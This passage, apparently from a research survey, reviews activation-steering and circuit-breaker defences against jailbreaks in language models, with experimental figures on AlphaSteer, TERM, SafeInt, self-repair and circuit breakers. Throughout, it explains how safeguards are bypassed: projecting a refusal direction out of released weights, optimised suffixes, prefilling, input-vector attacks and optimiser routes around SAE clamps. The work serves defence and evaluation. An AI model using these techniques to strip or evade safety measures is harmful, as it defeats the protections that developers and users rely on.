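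Arditi and colleagues' result still shows that one well-chosen direction is often enough to turn refusal on or off, but it does not show that the model represents refusal along only one direction. The exact choice of direction may matter little to a developer who wants to induce refusal. It matters more when the goal is to protect refusal, because a defence trained against the removal of one direction may leave the model open to the removal of another.

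### Steering as a defence

Adding a refusal vector on every prompt blocks attacks, but it can make a model nearly useless. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with seven jailbreak methods. The undefended model resisted about half of the attacks, and the steered model resisted all of them. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the share that the model answered fell from 92% to 4%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same kind of steering cut accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 96% to 1%.

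The effect also depends on the vector's strength. In the 2026 replication, adding the original difference-in-means vector at layer 12 made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests in coherent sentences. When the researcher rescaled the direction to length 1 and multiplied it by 20, the model repeated the word "prohibited" until it reached the length limit.

AlphaSteer makes the steering depend on the prompt. At each steered layer it computes

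h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix fitted in advance. The fit aims to make Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. To do this, it first finds the directions in which the activations of harmless prompts have almost no component, and allows Δ to respond only to those. If all harmless activations had the form (a, 0), for example, Δ would respond only to the second coordinate. A harmless prompt at (5, 0) would get no steering, while a malicious prompt at (5, 2) would.

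With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted about 92% of the attacks and still answered 91% of the XSTest prompts. Its GSM8K score was 84%, compared with 81% for the undefended model. The method depends on malicious prompts producing different activations from harmless ones at the steered layers. It would not steer a jailbreak whose activations had components only in the harmless directions.

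The clearest comparisons by depth come from two other defences. The first, in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), monitors how widely the attention heads at one layer spread their attention as the model writes, compared with when it read the prompt. It does not use a refusal direction. If attention stays unusually diffuse, the method multiplies what a chosen layer adds to the residual stream by a factor between 1 and −1. A factor of 1 leaves the contribution unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it.

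Dang and colleagues varied which layer they monitored and which layer they modified in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the results for monitoring layer 8, with the share of blocked attacks averaged over two jailbreak methods.

| Modified layer | Attacks blocked | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96.5% | 6.0% |
| 12 | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 11.2% |
| 24 | 96.0% | 5.6% |
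| 32 | 98.0% | 98.8% |

Over-refusal was between 1.2% and 11.2% when the modified layer was 12, 16 or 24, whichever of the tested layers was monitored. When the modified layer was 32, the last layer, over-refusal was always above 96%. The best combination monitored and modified layer 12, blocking 99% of attacks with 1.2% over-refusal. Measuring only blocked attacks would have shown little difference between modifying layer 12 and modifying layer 32.

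The result at layer 32 may reflect garbled text rather than refusals. Dang and colleagues counted a harmless prompt as over-refused whenever the model failed to give a substantive answer, which would include garbled text. Garbled text would also count as a blocked attack. Layer 32 is the last layer, so no later layer can adjust to a change in its contribution before the model chooses a word, and reversing that contribution could easily damage the text. Layer 32 is a bad site for this method either way, but the figures don't show that late layers are especially good at producing refusals.

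The method helped some models much more than others. Across seven jailbreak methods, it raised the share of blocked attacks from 38% to 97% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 67% to 68% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, 15.9% of attack prompts changed from successful to blocked, while 8.6% changed from blocked to successful. That model's over-refusal rate also rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Dang and colleagues left testing the method against attacks designed to defeat it for future work.

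Dang and colleagues also compared their method with AlphaSteer on six shared jailbreak methods. On Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer blocked 99% of attacks and their method blocked 89%, but AlphaSteer also refused 20.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 5.2% for theirs. Most of AlphaSteer's over-refusal was already present in the undefended model, which refused 18% of the same harmless prompts in Sheng and colleagues' tests. The ranking of the two defences is also uncertain because the AlphaSteer figures were taken from Sheng and colleagues' published results, and the two teams' attacks seem to have differed in difficulty. Undefended Qwen2.5-7B resisted 92% of attempts with one jailbreak template in Dang and colleagues' tests, but only 25% in Sheng and colleagues'.

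*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes activations at one layer and measures the effect at later layers. Wu and colleagues observed that activations for jailbreak prompts differ from those for plainly harmful requests, which the models already refuse. They trained a small intervention at layer 12 that changes the last token's activation within a low-dimensional subspace. One term of the training loss pushes the later-layer activations of jailbreak prompts towards those of plainly harmful requests, and a second term keeps the activations of other prompts close to their original values.

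In Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with weak safety training, the target layers ran from layer 15 to the end of the network. One attack, which optimises a string of text, succeeded 90% of the time without the intervention and 0% with it. For another attack, in which a second language model rewrites the request, the success rate fell from 84% to 8%. The score for conversation quality fell only from 5.21 to 5.09 out of 10. When Wu and colleagues moved the intervention through layers 10 to 20, middle layers generally worked better than later ones, and layer 13 worked best. Starting the target layers later than layer 15 also weakened the defence.

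In Vicuna, layer 13 was also where a classifier trained on one kind of jailbreak best recognised other kinds. Localisation therefore predicted a good layer to steer here, unlike in the experiments on editing facts. But this is one match in one model, and the sweep measured success by matching refusal phrases. In a small test with two attacks optimised against the defended model, at most 6% of attempts succeeded. Wu and colleagues defended two models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Both are old, so the best layer could be different in current models.

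Both defences worked well around layer 12 of a 32-layer model, and layer 12 was also the source layer for the refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, so the early middle of the network is a reasonable place to start a search in models of this size. The best source layer can be much later in other models, and in Qwen-72B it was more than three quarters of the way through.

### Steering against over-refusal

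Developers can also steer in the opposite direction, to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five such steering methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods reduced over-refusal while largely preserving fluency, general knowledge and refusal of plainly harmful requests. But when Goyal and Daumé placed jailbreak text before the harmful requests, the steered models complied substantially more often than the original ones.

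Steering weakened resistance to jailbreaks even when Goyal and Daumé designed it to protect justified refusals. One method computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified ones, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second. For the other methods, they added versions that explicitly controlled for refusal of harmful requests.

A refusal threshold could explain this. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 3, and a plainly harmful request produces a signal of 8. A jailbreak weakens the signal to 4, but the model still refuses. Steering that subtracts 2 leaves the plain request at 6 and the jailbreak at 2, so the model now refuses only the plain request. A test that used only plain requests would miss the change.

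Arditi and colleagues found some evidence that jailbreaks weaken the signal in this way. In Qwen-1.8B, appending an adversarial suffix, an optimised string of text, to harmful requests reduced the component along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that wrote most strongly along the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix in one small model, but it suggests that a developer who weakens refusal to make a model more helpful should also test the steered model on jailbreaks.

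Goyal and Daumé did not test steering with sparse autoencoder units. They cite earlier findings that it performs worse than steering activations directly, that it can reduce a model's abilities, and that autoencoders often fail to find a small, interpretable set of units for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a shared core of refusal units, so the units may still be useful for analysis. But steering with them currently has less support as a defence against jailbreaks than the other methods here.

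### From a run-time hook to a changed checkpoint

All these defences need extra code while the model runs. The slowdown can be small, and Dang and colleagues' method kept 94% of the undefended model's speed. But this code is easy to remove, so a developer releasing an open model would have to put the intervention into the weights.

Arditi and colleagues point out that a constant vector can be converted to a bias in the previous layer's MLP block. The bias still affects every prompt equally, so it causes the same over-refusal. More selective methods are harder to convert. A constant bias cannot reproduce AlphaSteer's correction, which depends on the current activation, or Dang and colleagues' method, which depends on a signal that builds up over many tokens.

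C-Δθ, a 2026 method for circuit-restricted weight editing, changes only the weights in a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. It saves the edited weights as a new checkpoint, which replaces the run-time hook. Standard software can run this checkpoint with no extra computation per token, and the intervention can't be lost by leaving out a hook.

A provider that edits the weights instead of using a hook gives up some flexibility. The provider can change a hook's strength for one customer, or switch the hook off as soon as it causes problems. To adjust or undo a weight edit, the provider has to load different weights, and people who have already downloaded the model may keep the faulty version. Restricting the edit to a circuit also requires finding the right one, and localisation does not always identify the best place to edit.

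Building a safety intervention into the weights does not stop an attacker who can edit them. The attacker can compute a new refusal direction from the released model and project it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, without knowing which weights the developer changed.

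## How later computation weakens or bypasses an intervention

An intervention can lose its effect while it is still in place. Researchers use words such as "recovery" and "self-repair" for at least four different ways this can happen. An added signal may fade before it reaches the output. Later components may make up for part of what the developer removed. The behaviour may come back by a route that the intervention doesn't cover. The model may also write off-target text for a while and then correct itself, with the intervention still running. Intervening at more layers helps against some of these but not others, so a developer needs to know which one is happening.

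### Signals that fade before the output

Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, answers some harmful requests in languages such as Hindi that it refuses in English. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tried to restore the missing refusals with a harm vector, computed as a difference in means. They added the vector at layer 10, counting from 0, and used the logit lens to see how far the signal travelled in a single pass. The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, which the model normally does only after the last layer. The table gives the natural logarithm of the refusal token's probability.

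| Layer | Without the vector | With the vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

At layer 10, the vector raised the refusal token's log-probability by 1.7 nats, multiplying its probability by about 5.5. At the output, the token was less likely with the vector than without it, though its probability was negligible in both runs. Kompella and Mahajan's figures show nearly all of the increase still present at layer 12, although they write that it decays within about two layers. Adding the vector at several layers made the increase last only one or two layers longer. No setting they tried changed layers 15 to 18 in a single pass.

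Later layers can cancel a vector added to the residual stream by writing its negative, or dilute it by writing a lot of other information. Suppose a vector of length 4 is added to a stream of length 15, so the vector is 27% as long as the stream. If later layers expand the stream to length 100 and leave the vector unchanged, that share falls to 4%. Each block rescales the stream before reading it, so later blocks would respond much less to the vector.

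A developer can tell cancellation from dilution by measuring the component along the vector at each later layer, both its size and its share of the stream's length. Cancellation lowers both, while dilution lowers only the share. Dilution is plausible in Sarvam-30B, where the difference between refusing and complying runs grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18 and was nearly perpendicular to the harm vector at every layer.

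Another test is to add a vector v at layer k and subtract it again at a later layer m. What remains is

Δ_k + … + Δ_(m−1)

which is how the layers in between changed their own contributions in response to v. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this test in two models on four word tasks. Subtracting the vector early eliminated its effect on the answer. The effect survived only when they subtracted it late in the network, so the layers in between had not quickly turned the vector into a lasting signal of their own. A vector like this has to persist in the stream through much of the network, which leaves it exposed to cancellation and dilution.

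One remedy is to make the steering vector very large. Shih and colleagues gave each model scrambled examples of a task, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, then used steering vectors to restore the correct behaviour. These vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between a scrambled and a correct run in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to the size of that difference.

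Natural-sized edits worked when Shih and colleagues repeated them at many layers. When they copied in the final token's activation from a correct run at one layer and every later one, both models chose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Copying it at a single layer gave less than 2% of that improvement. One natural-sized edit may not have been enough because the earlier tokens still carried the scrambled examples, which later layers could read through attention. The evidence covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there.

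*Stories in Space* (2026) reports an experiment that steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's judgement of a story's mood. The effect of steering at a single early layer disappeared within a few layers, while the effect of steering at every layer from 7 to 14 lasted to the output. Steering at eight layers also adds a larger total change, so the longer-lasting effect may come partly from strength. The vector that failed at one layer came from a probe's weights, whereas a difference-in-means vector worked at a single layer, so the choice of vector also mattered. *CircuitSteer* (2026) also steers at successive layers, arguing that aligned vectors keep the residual stream from drifting back between interventions.

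### Repeating the signal at every token

In Sarvam-30B, repeating the intervention at every generated token worked much better than intervening at more layers within one pass. Applying the harm vector at layer 10 for each token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random vector of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

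*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also recommends repeating the intervention. In its experiments, changing one token's activation at layer 16 had a visible effect up to layer 31 in the same pass, but only a limited effect on the pass for the next token.

Repeating the intervention at each token gives later tokens more altered activations to attend to. It can also change the generated text. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a small push on each token could add up to a different conclusion. Kompella and Mahajan think that refusal in this model develops during generation. They warn that a model without written reasoning may behave differently, and their experiments on a second model did not test this.

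The layer also made a large difference. At the same strength, the repeated vector produced refusals in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The 80% at layer 10 is higher than the 65% in the main experiment, probably because the prompts differed. The trend is therefore more reliable than the individual figures. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12.

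The vector worked best in the first half of the network, even though its effect on the refusal token faded within a single pass. The logit lens tracks a signal's effect on one particular word, but it can miss a signal that changes the answer by influencing many earlier words. A developer who sees a signal fade should still generate full answers with the intervention on before rejecting the layer.

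### The cost of intervening late

If a signal fades as it passes through the network, a developer could intervene at the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan tried this in Sarvam-30B, where every layer but the first has a mixture-of-experts block in place of the MLP block. A mixture-of-experts block contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. In the last layer, this block pushed towards refusal, while the attention block pushed against it.

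They measured side effects with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. The original model scored about 15. The table shows how often each change turned a harmful answer into a refusal.

| Change in the last layer | Refusals gained | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
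| Expert block's output doubled | 50%, with degraded text | 2.16 times |
| Output of one always-active expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 times |

Halving the attention output was the only one of these changes that produced many refusals with few side effects, and it made the model refuse one of 35 harmless prompts. Amplifying the push towards refusal damaged the text. The 50% figure for doubling the expert block also comes from only six prompts. Editing a few selected attention heads barely changed perplexity, but the model refused no more often than the original.

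Kompella and Mahajan did not measure the perplexity of the early steering that recovered 65% of refusals, so their results don't show that intervening early degrades the text less. They show that the damage from a late intervention depends heavily on which component the developer changes. Amplifying the expert blocks in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59%, but stronger settings made the text incoherent.

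### Compensation by later components

Compensation appears when a researcher removes a component and the output changes less than expected. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers first measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's top answer token. They then replaced an attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured the total change in the logit.

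When a middle layer was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly contributed 10 units would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 3. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than it had before the removal. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary training text. They defined

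self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded what the head had contributed, so the prediction improved when they removed the head.

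Some self-repair happens even when later attention and MLP blocks don't respond to the intervention. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. If the correct token's logit is 15 and rescaling raises it by 2%, that adds 0.3, which would reduce a drop of 0.5 to about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

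They also found neurons that partly erase what an earlier head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, reading the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron has just stopped subtracting, but it seems to have repaired the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that judged whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, and at λ = −1 they have the values they would take for the opposite statement.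 At λ = 0 they are halfway between and favour neither verdict. The contribution of a later component to the verdict is then approximately

E = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core signal is neutral, and γ measures how strongly it responds to that signal. If γ is negative, the component works against the core.

Suppose own = 1, γ = −3, and the core contributes 10λ. In the normal model (λ = 1), the later component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is 10 − 2 = 8. At λ = 0, the core contributes nothing and the later component contributes 1, so the total is 1. Neutralising the core therefore lowers the total by 7 instead of 10. A researcher who compared only these two states would see the component switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might think that the damage had activated a backup.

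Intermediate doses can distinguish the two explanations. At λ = 0.5, the formula predicts a contribution of −0.5, while a backup that activates only after the signal is gone would still contribute −2. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines' predictions were typically off by about 9% of a component's range of response. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the core; 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it.

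This is good evidence that the compensators in this task were active before any ablation. But the task was a true/false verdict at a single token, and the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They claim the response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural activations, because it levels off beyond that. The half doses fall within this range, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. The formula also held for seven of ten attention heads in a circuit in GPT-2 Small, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test refusal or any other behaviour that spans many tokens.

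If refusal follows a similar rule, a developer could measure the opposition at a few moderate strengths and allow for it when choosing the dose. In the example, each unit of dose changes the total by 7 instead of 10. This calculation might fail for steering vectors far larger than natural activations, like those Shih and colleagues needed. A developer can also add a second intervention that acts on the compensators or comes after them, as directional ablation at every layer does. Halving the last layer's attention output in Sarvam-30B fits this approach, because that block opposed refusal in the unmodified model.

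An ablation can have a small effect even when nothing compensates for it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) examines how a model detects steering, and found that removing the five most important attention heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper links this to self-repair, but the result would be the same if heads at other layers had carried the same information all along. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by comparing the other heads' contributions before and after the removal, since these change only if the heads compensate.

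### Other routes to the same behaviour

An intervention can do exactly what the developer intended inside the model and still leave the suppressed behaviour recoverable. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested defences that clamp sparse autoencoder units, holding them at fixed values while the model runs. With the clamp on throughout, an optimiser searched for a small change to the residual stream that would restore the suppressed behaviour while keeping the clamped units close to their fixed values.

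One test used a clamp meant to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, Cui and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that the original model answered correctly with the options in every possible order. In 91 cases, the clamp turned a right answer into a wrong one. The optimiser restored the right answer in 90 of them with no measured change in the clamped units.

In another test, a clamp spread over several layers made Gemma-2B refuse 24 harmful requests it had originally answered. The optimiser removed the refusal in 23 cases, but only 15 of the new responses were close to the original answers. An automatic check of how the responses began still classed four of the 24 as partial refusals.

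Cui and colleagues distinguish a feature that influences a behaviour from one that the behaviour must pass through. Suppose a model answers a request whenever the sum of two features, a and b, is greater than 3, and normally a = 4 and b = 0. Clamping a to 0 stops the answer, so a influences the behaviour. But raising b to 4 restores the answer while a is still 0. An ordinary steering or ablation experiment would reveal the influence of a but not the route through b.

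In the refusal test, this other route ran mostly through information that the autoencoder doesn't represent. An autoencoder reproduces an activation only approximately, and the usual clamping method adds the remainder back to the stream. When Cui and colleagues applied only the part of the optimiser's change in this remainder, they removed 23 of the 24 refusals. Applying only the part in unclamped autoencoder units removed two.

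Clamping more units is therefore unlikely to close the route. In a separate sweep, Cui and colleagues clamped between 5 and 61 units at layer 11, and the optimiser removed at least 93% of the refusals at every size. With 61 units, it removed all 64 refusals, but only 8 of the responses resembled the original answers, which they attribute to the wider clamp degrading the model's output. A defence that covers the other routes would also have to constrain the unexplained remainder, or include training the model against attempts to recover the behaviour.

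The optimiser found these routes. Cui and colleagues counted only cases in which the clamped model, without the optimiser, gave a wrong answer or refused. The optimiser also worked towards a known target, so in the biology test it might have pushed the model towards the correct letter without restoring the knowledge behind it. One could check this by testing whether a change of the same size could produce a chosen wrong letter just as easily.

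The search also requires access to the model's activations and gradients, and an attacker with that access could usually turn the clamp off. The search is therefore more useful for testing what the clamp fails to block than as a realistic attack. Optimised vectors appended to the prompt also removed refusals, but they moved the clamped units much more than the search did. Neither method changes the weights, unlike relearning, where an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model.

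### Self-correction in later tokens

A model can also return to its original task after it has begun to follow the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on.

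Explicit recoveries of this kind were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of nearly 4,900 steered responses. About half of these restarts improved the answer, so the recovery rate was 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues saw no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. They counted only explicit restarts, so their figures exclude answers that drift back to the topic without comment.

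The model can restart without detecting the steering vector, because reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model continue the off-topic beginnings of steered answers. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched test. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones, so steering made a successful correction harder.

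It is less clear why the text improves after the restart. In 447 cases of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of three kinds of text written under steering, out of 100. Answers with no on-topic text before them scored 8.7, continuations of an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from other processes inside the model.

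There is some evidence that the model's internal activity contributes to its recovery from steering. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder units associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random units did not. Prompts had a larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of responses with restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A developer should therefore test steering with the system prompt that the deployed model will use.

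McKenzie and colleagues steered at only one layer at a time, so their results don't show whether steering at more layers would suppress the corrections. More layers might make a correction harder to complete, but the model could still attend to the off-topic text it had already written. McKenzie and colleagues also left safety-related steering for future work. A model steered to refuse might abandon its refusal partway through, and a model that an attacker steers to comply might stop and refuse. Scoring only the first few words of an answer would miss both, so tests of steering need to score complete answers, as long as those the deployed model would write.

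## Circuit breakers and the choice of target layers

Refusal usually happens at the start of an answer, which is why prefilling the answer's first words works so well as an attack. Circuit breakers act on the harmful answer itself. A developer trains the model so that its activations diverge from their original values when it processes harmful text, which makes the answer incoherent. This training changes the weights, so the method needs no hook to modify activations at inference time.

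*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers. The main version, representation rerouting, measures its loss at layers 10 and 20. Related methods use a single middle layer, a few late layers or the whole upper part of the network, and very few experiments compare these placements directly.

### How representation rerouting works

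The developer needs two sets of text. The harmful set pairs harmful requests with answers that fulfil them. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should not change, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look dangerous.

Because Llama-3 already refuses well, Zou and colleagues added correct refusals to the retain set and harmful answers without the requests to the harmful set. They left out the requests because a harmful request can put the model into a state close to refusal, and the method has to disrupt the state in which the model is already writing harmful text. Adding the answers without requests lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

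Training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has trainable adapters. Both copies read the same text, and the method records their activations at the target layers. Let a be the frozen copy's activation and b the other copy's. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_h = max(0, cos(a, b)), where cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a||b|)

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On retain text, the loss is the distance between the activations:

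L_r = |a − b|

The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training:

L = c_h L_h + c_r L_r, with c_h = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps, and α is a constant, which Zou and colleagues set to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral.

Suppose the frozen copy has the activation (3, 4) on some harmful text. If the trained copy has (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. At (−4, 3) the cosine is 0 and the loss disappears. At (−3, −4) the cosine is −1 but the loss is still 0, so training gains nothing by pushing past a right angle. Suppose training has also moved a harmless activation from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), for a retain loss of 0.5. If the harmful activation is at (4, 3) and α is 10, the total loss halfway through training is

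7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45

Training starts with a weight of 10 on disrupting harmful activations and 0 on limiting the side effects, and gradually shifts to a weight of 5 on each.

The loss does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues saw attacked models begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text. The cosine in the loss also does not depend on the length of an activation, and they found that lengths often grew sharply once the disruption began.

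The loss can reach zero while the harmful information remains. For example, rotating every activation by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which brings the loss to zero, but rotating it back recovers the original. The later layers can't use the rotated activation because their weights are still fitted to the original directions. Nobody has shown that trained models do anything as simple as a rotation, but the example shows how rerouting could block harmful answers while leaving the underlying knowledge recoverable.

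Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations towards a random vector, as one unlearning method does. Training with this target did not converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, it lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but reduced conversation quality more.

### Why two depths might be better than one

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B both have 32 layers. In each, the target layers were 10 and 20, and training updated adapters on every weight matrix in layers 0 to 20. The loss at layer 10 could change only the adapters in layers 0 to 10, while the loss at layer 20 could change all of them. Layers 21 to 31 kept their original weights. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

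Zou and colleagues give no reason for using two depths. One possible reason is that if layer 10 were the only target, layers 11 to 20 might rebuild the harmful activation from information the disruption left intact. The loss at layer 20 penalises the model if the original direction has returned by that layer.

If layer 20 is the only target, training could lower the loss by changing only the few layers just below it. Most of the network would still process the harmful text normally, and an attacker would have to counteract only a short stretch of disrupted computation. Adding layer 10 as a target forces the disruption to begin earlier.

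Layers 21 to 31 receive information from the lower layers only through the residual streams that leave layer 20. An attacker who restored those streams for every token would therefore also undo the effect of the damage at layer 10. The attacker doesn't have to undo the damage at each target layer separately, though targeting two layers may make the original streams harder to restore.

A direct test of whether both target layers are necessary would be to train the same model with the loss applied at layer 10 alone, layer 20 alone and both together, keeping the data, adapters and total loss weight the same. Zou and colleagues varied the data and the loss but not the layers. They also measured how activations changed while the model read the beginning of a harmful answer. Cosine similarity with the original activations fell from layer 10 onwards and barely changed at layer 5. This confirms that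 training disrupted the layers it targeted, but because it targeted both at once, the result can't show whether both were necessary.

Zou and colleagues also used a single target layer in a model that takes images as well as text. Its language part was Mistral-7B. They targeted layer 16 and trained adapters only in layers 14 to 16. When they optimised images to make the model comply, the share of harmful prompts it answered fell from 91.0% in the original model to 14.3% with circuit breakers. One target layer and three trained layers can therefore give substantial protection. The result is little help in judging whether two targets would be better, because the training data and the attack both differed from those in the text experiments.

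### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the text models on HarmBench with attacks they had not used in training. The table gives attack success rates for some of the tests.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
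| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering away from refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The result for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, best fits the purpose of circuit breakers. Llama-3 refused most harmful requests when it wrote its own first words, but answered 85% of harmful requests under prefilling. With circuit breakers it answered 3%, because the disruption does not depend on the model starting with a refusal.

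The measured side effects were small. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10, fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change for Mistral and fell by half a point for Llama-3. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

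Zou and colleagues also used the same training data for a monitor that leaves the weights unchanged. They trained a small classifier on the activations at Mistral's layer 16 and at Llama-3's last layer, and stopped the answer as soon as the classifier flagged a token. On five of the tests, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 6.8% of the time with the monitor, 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% with neither. Checking activations throughout the answer therefore gave much of the benefit of circuit breakers. But the attacks were not designed to fool the classifier, and anyone running an open model could leave it out.

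### What later tests found

The research group Confirm Labs tested the model within days of its release and reported a much larger increase in refusals in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. On OR-Bench-80k, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. The choice of requests probably explains much of the difference from WildChat, since few ordinary conversations come close to a dangerous subject. XSTest would have been a closer match to OR-Bench, but Zou and colleagues had put it in the retain set, so it could not serve as an independent test.

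Confirm Labs also found weaknesses against new attacks. Many jailbreaks try to make a model open its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here are instructions". The circuit-breaker model was moderately vulnerable when the attack aimed for a different opening, such as the first item of a numbered list, and highly vulnerable to an attack guided by its internal activations.

Schwinn and Geisler re-examined attacks that optimise the input vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to real tokens. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that such attacks can get around defences based on internal representations. The success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% in the original tests may therefore depend as much on the strength of the attack as on the defence. Zou and colleagues described the access these attacks need as unrealistically strong. That is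 reasonable for a hosted model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose the input vectors.

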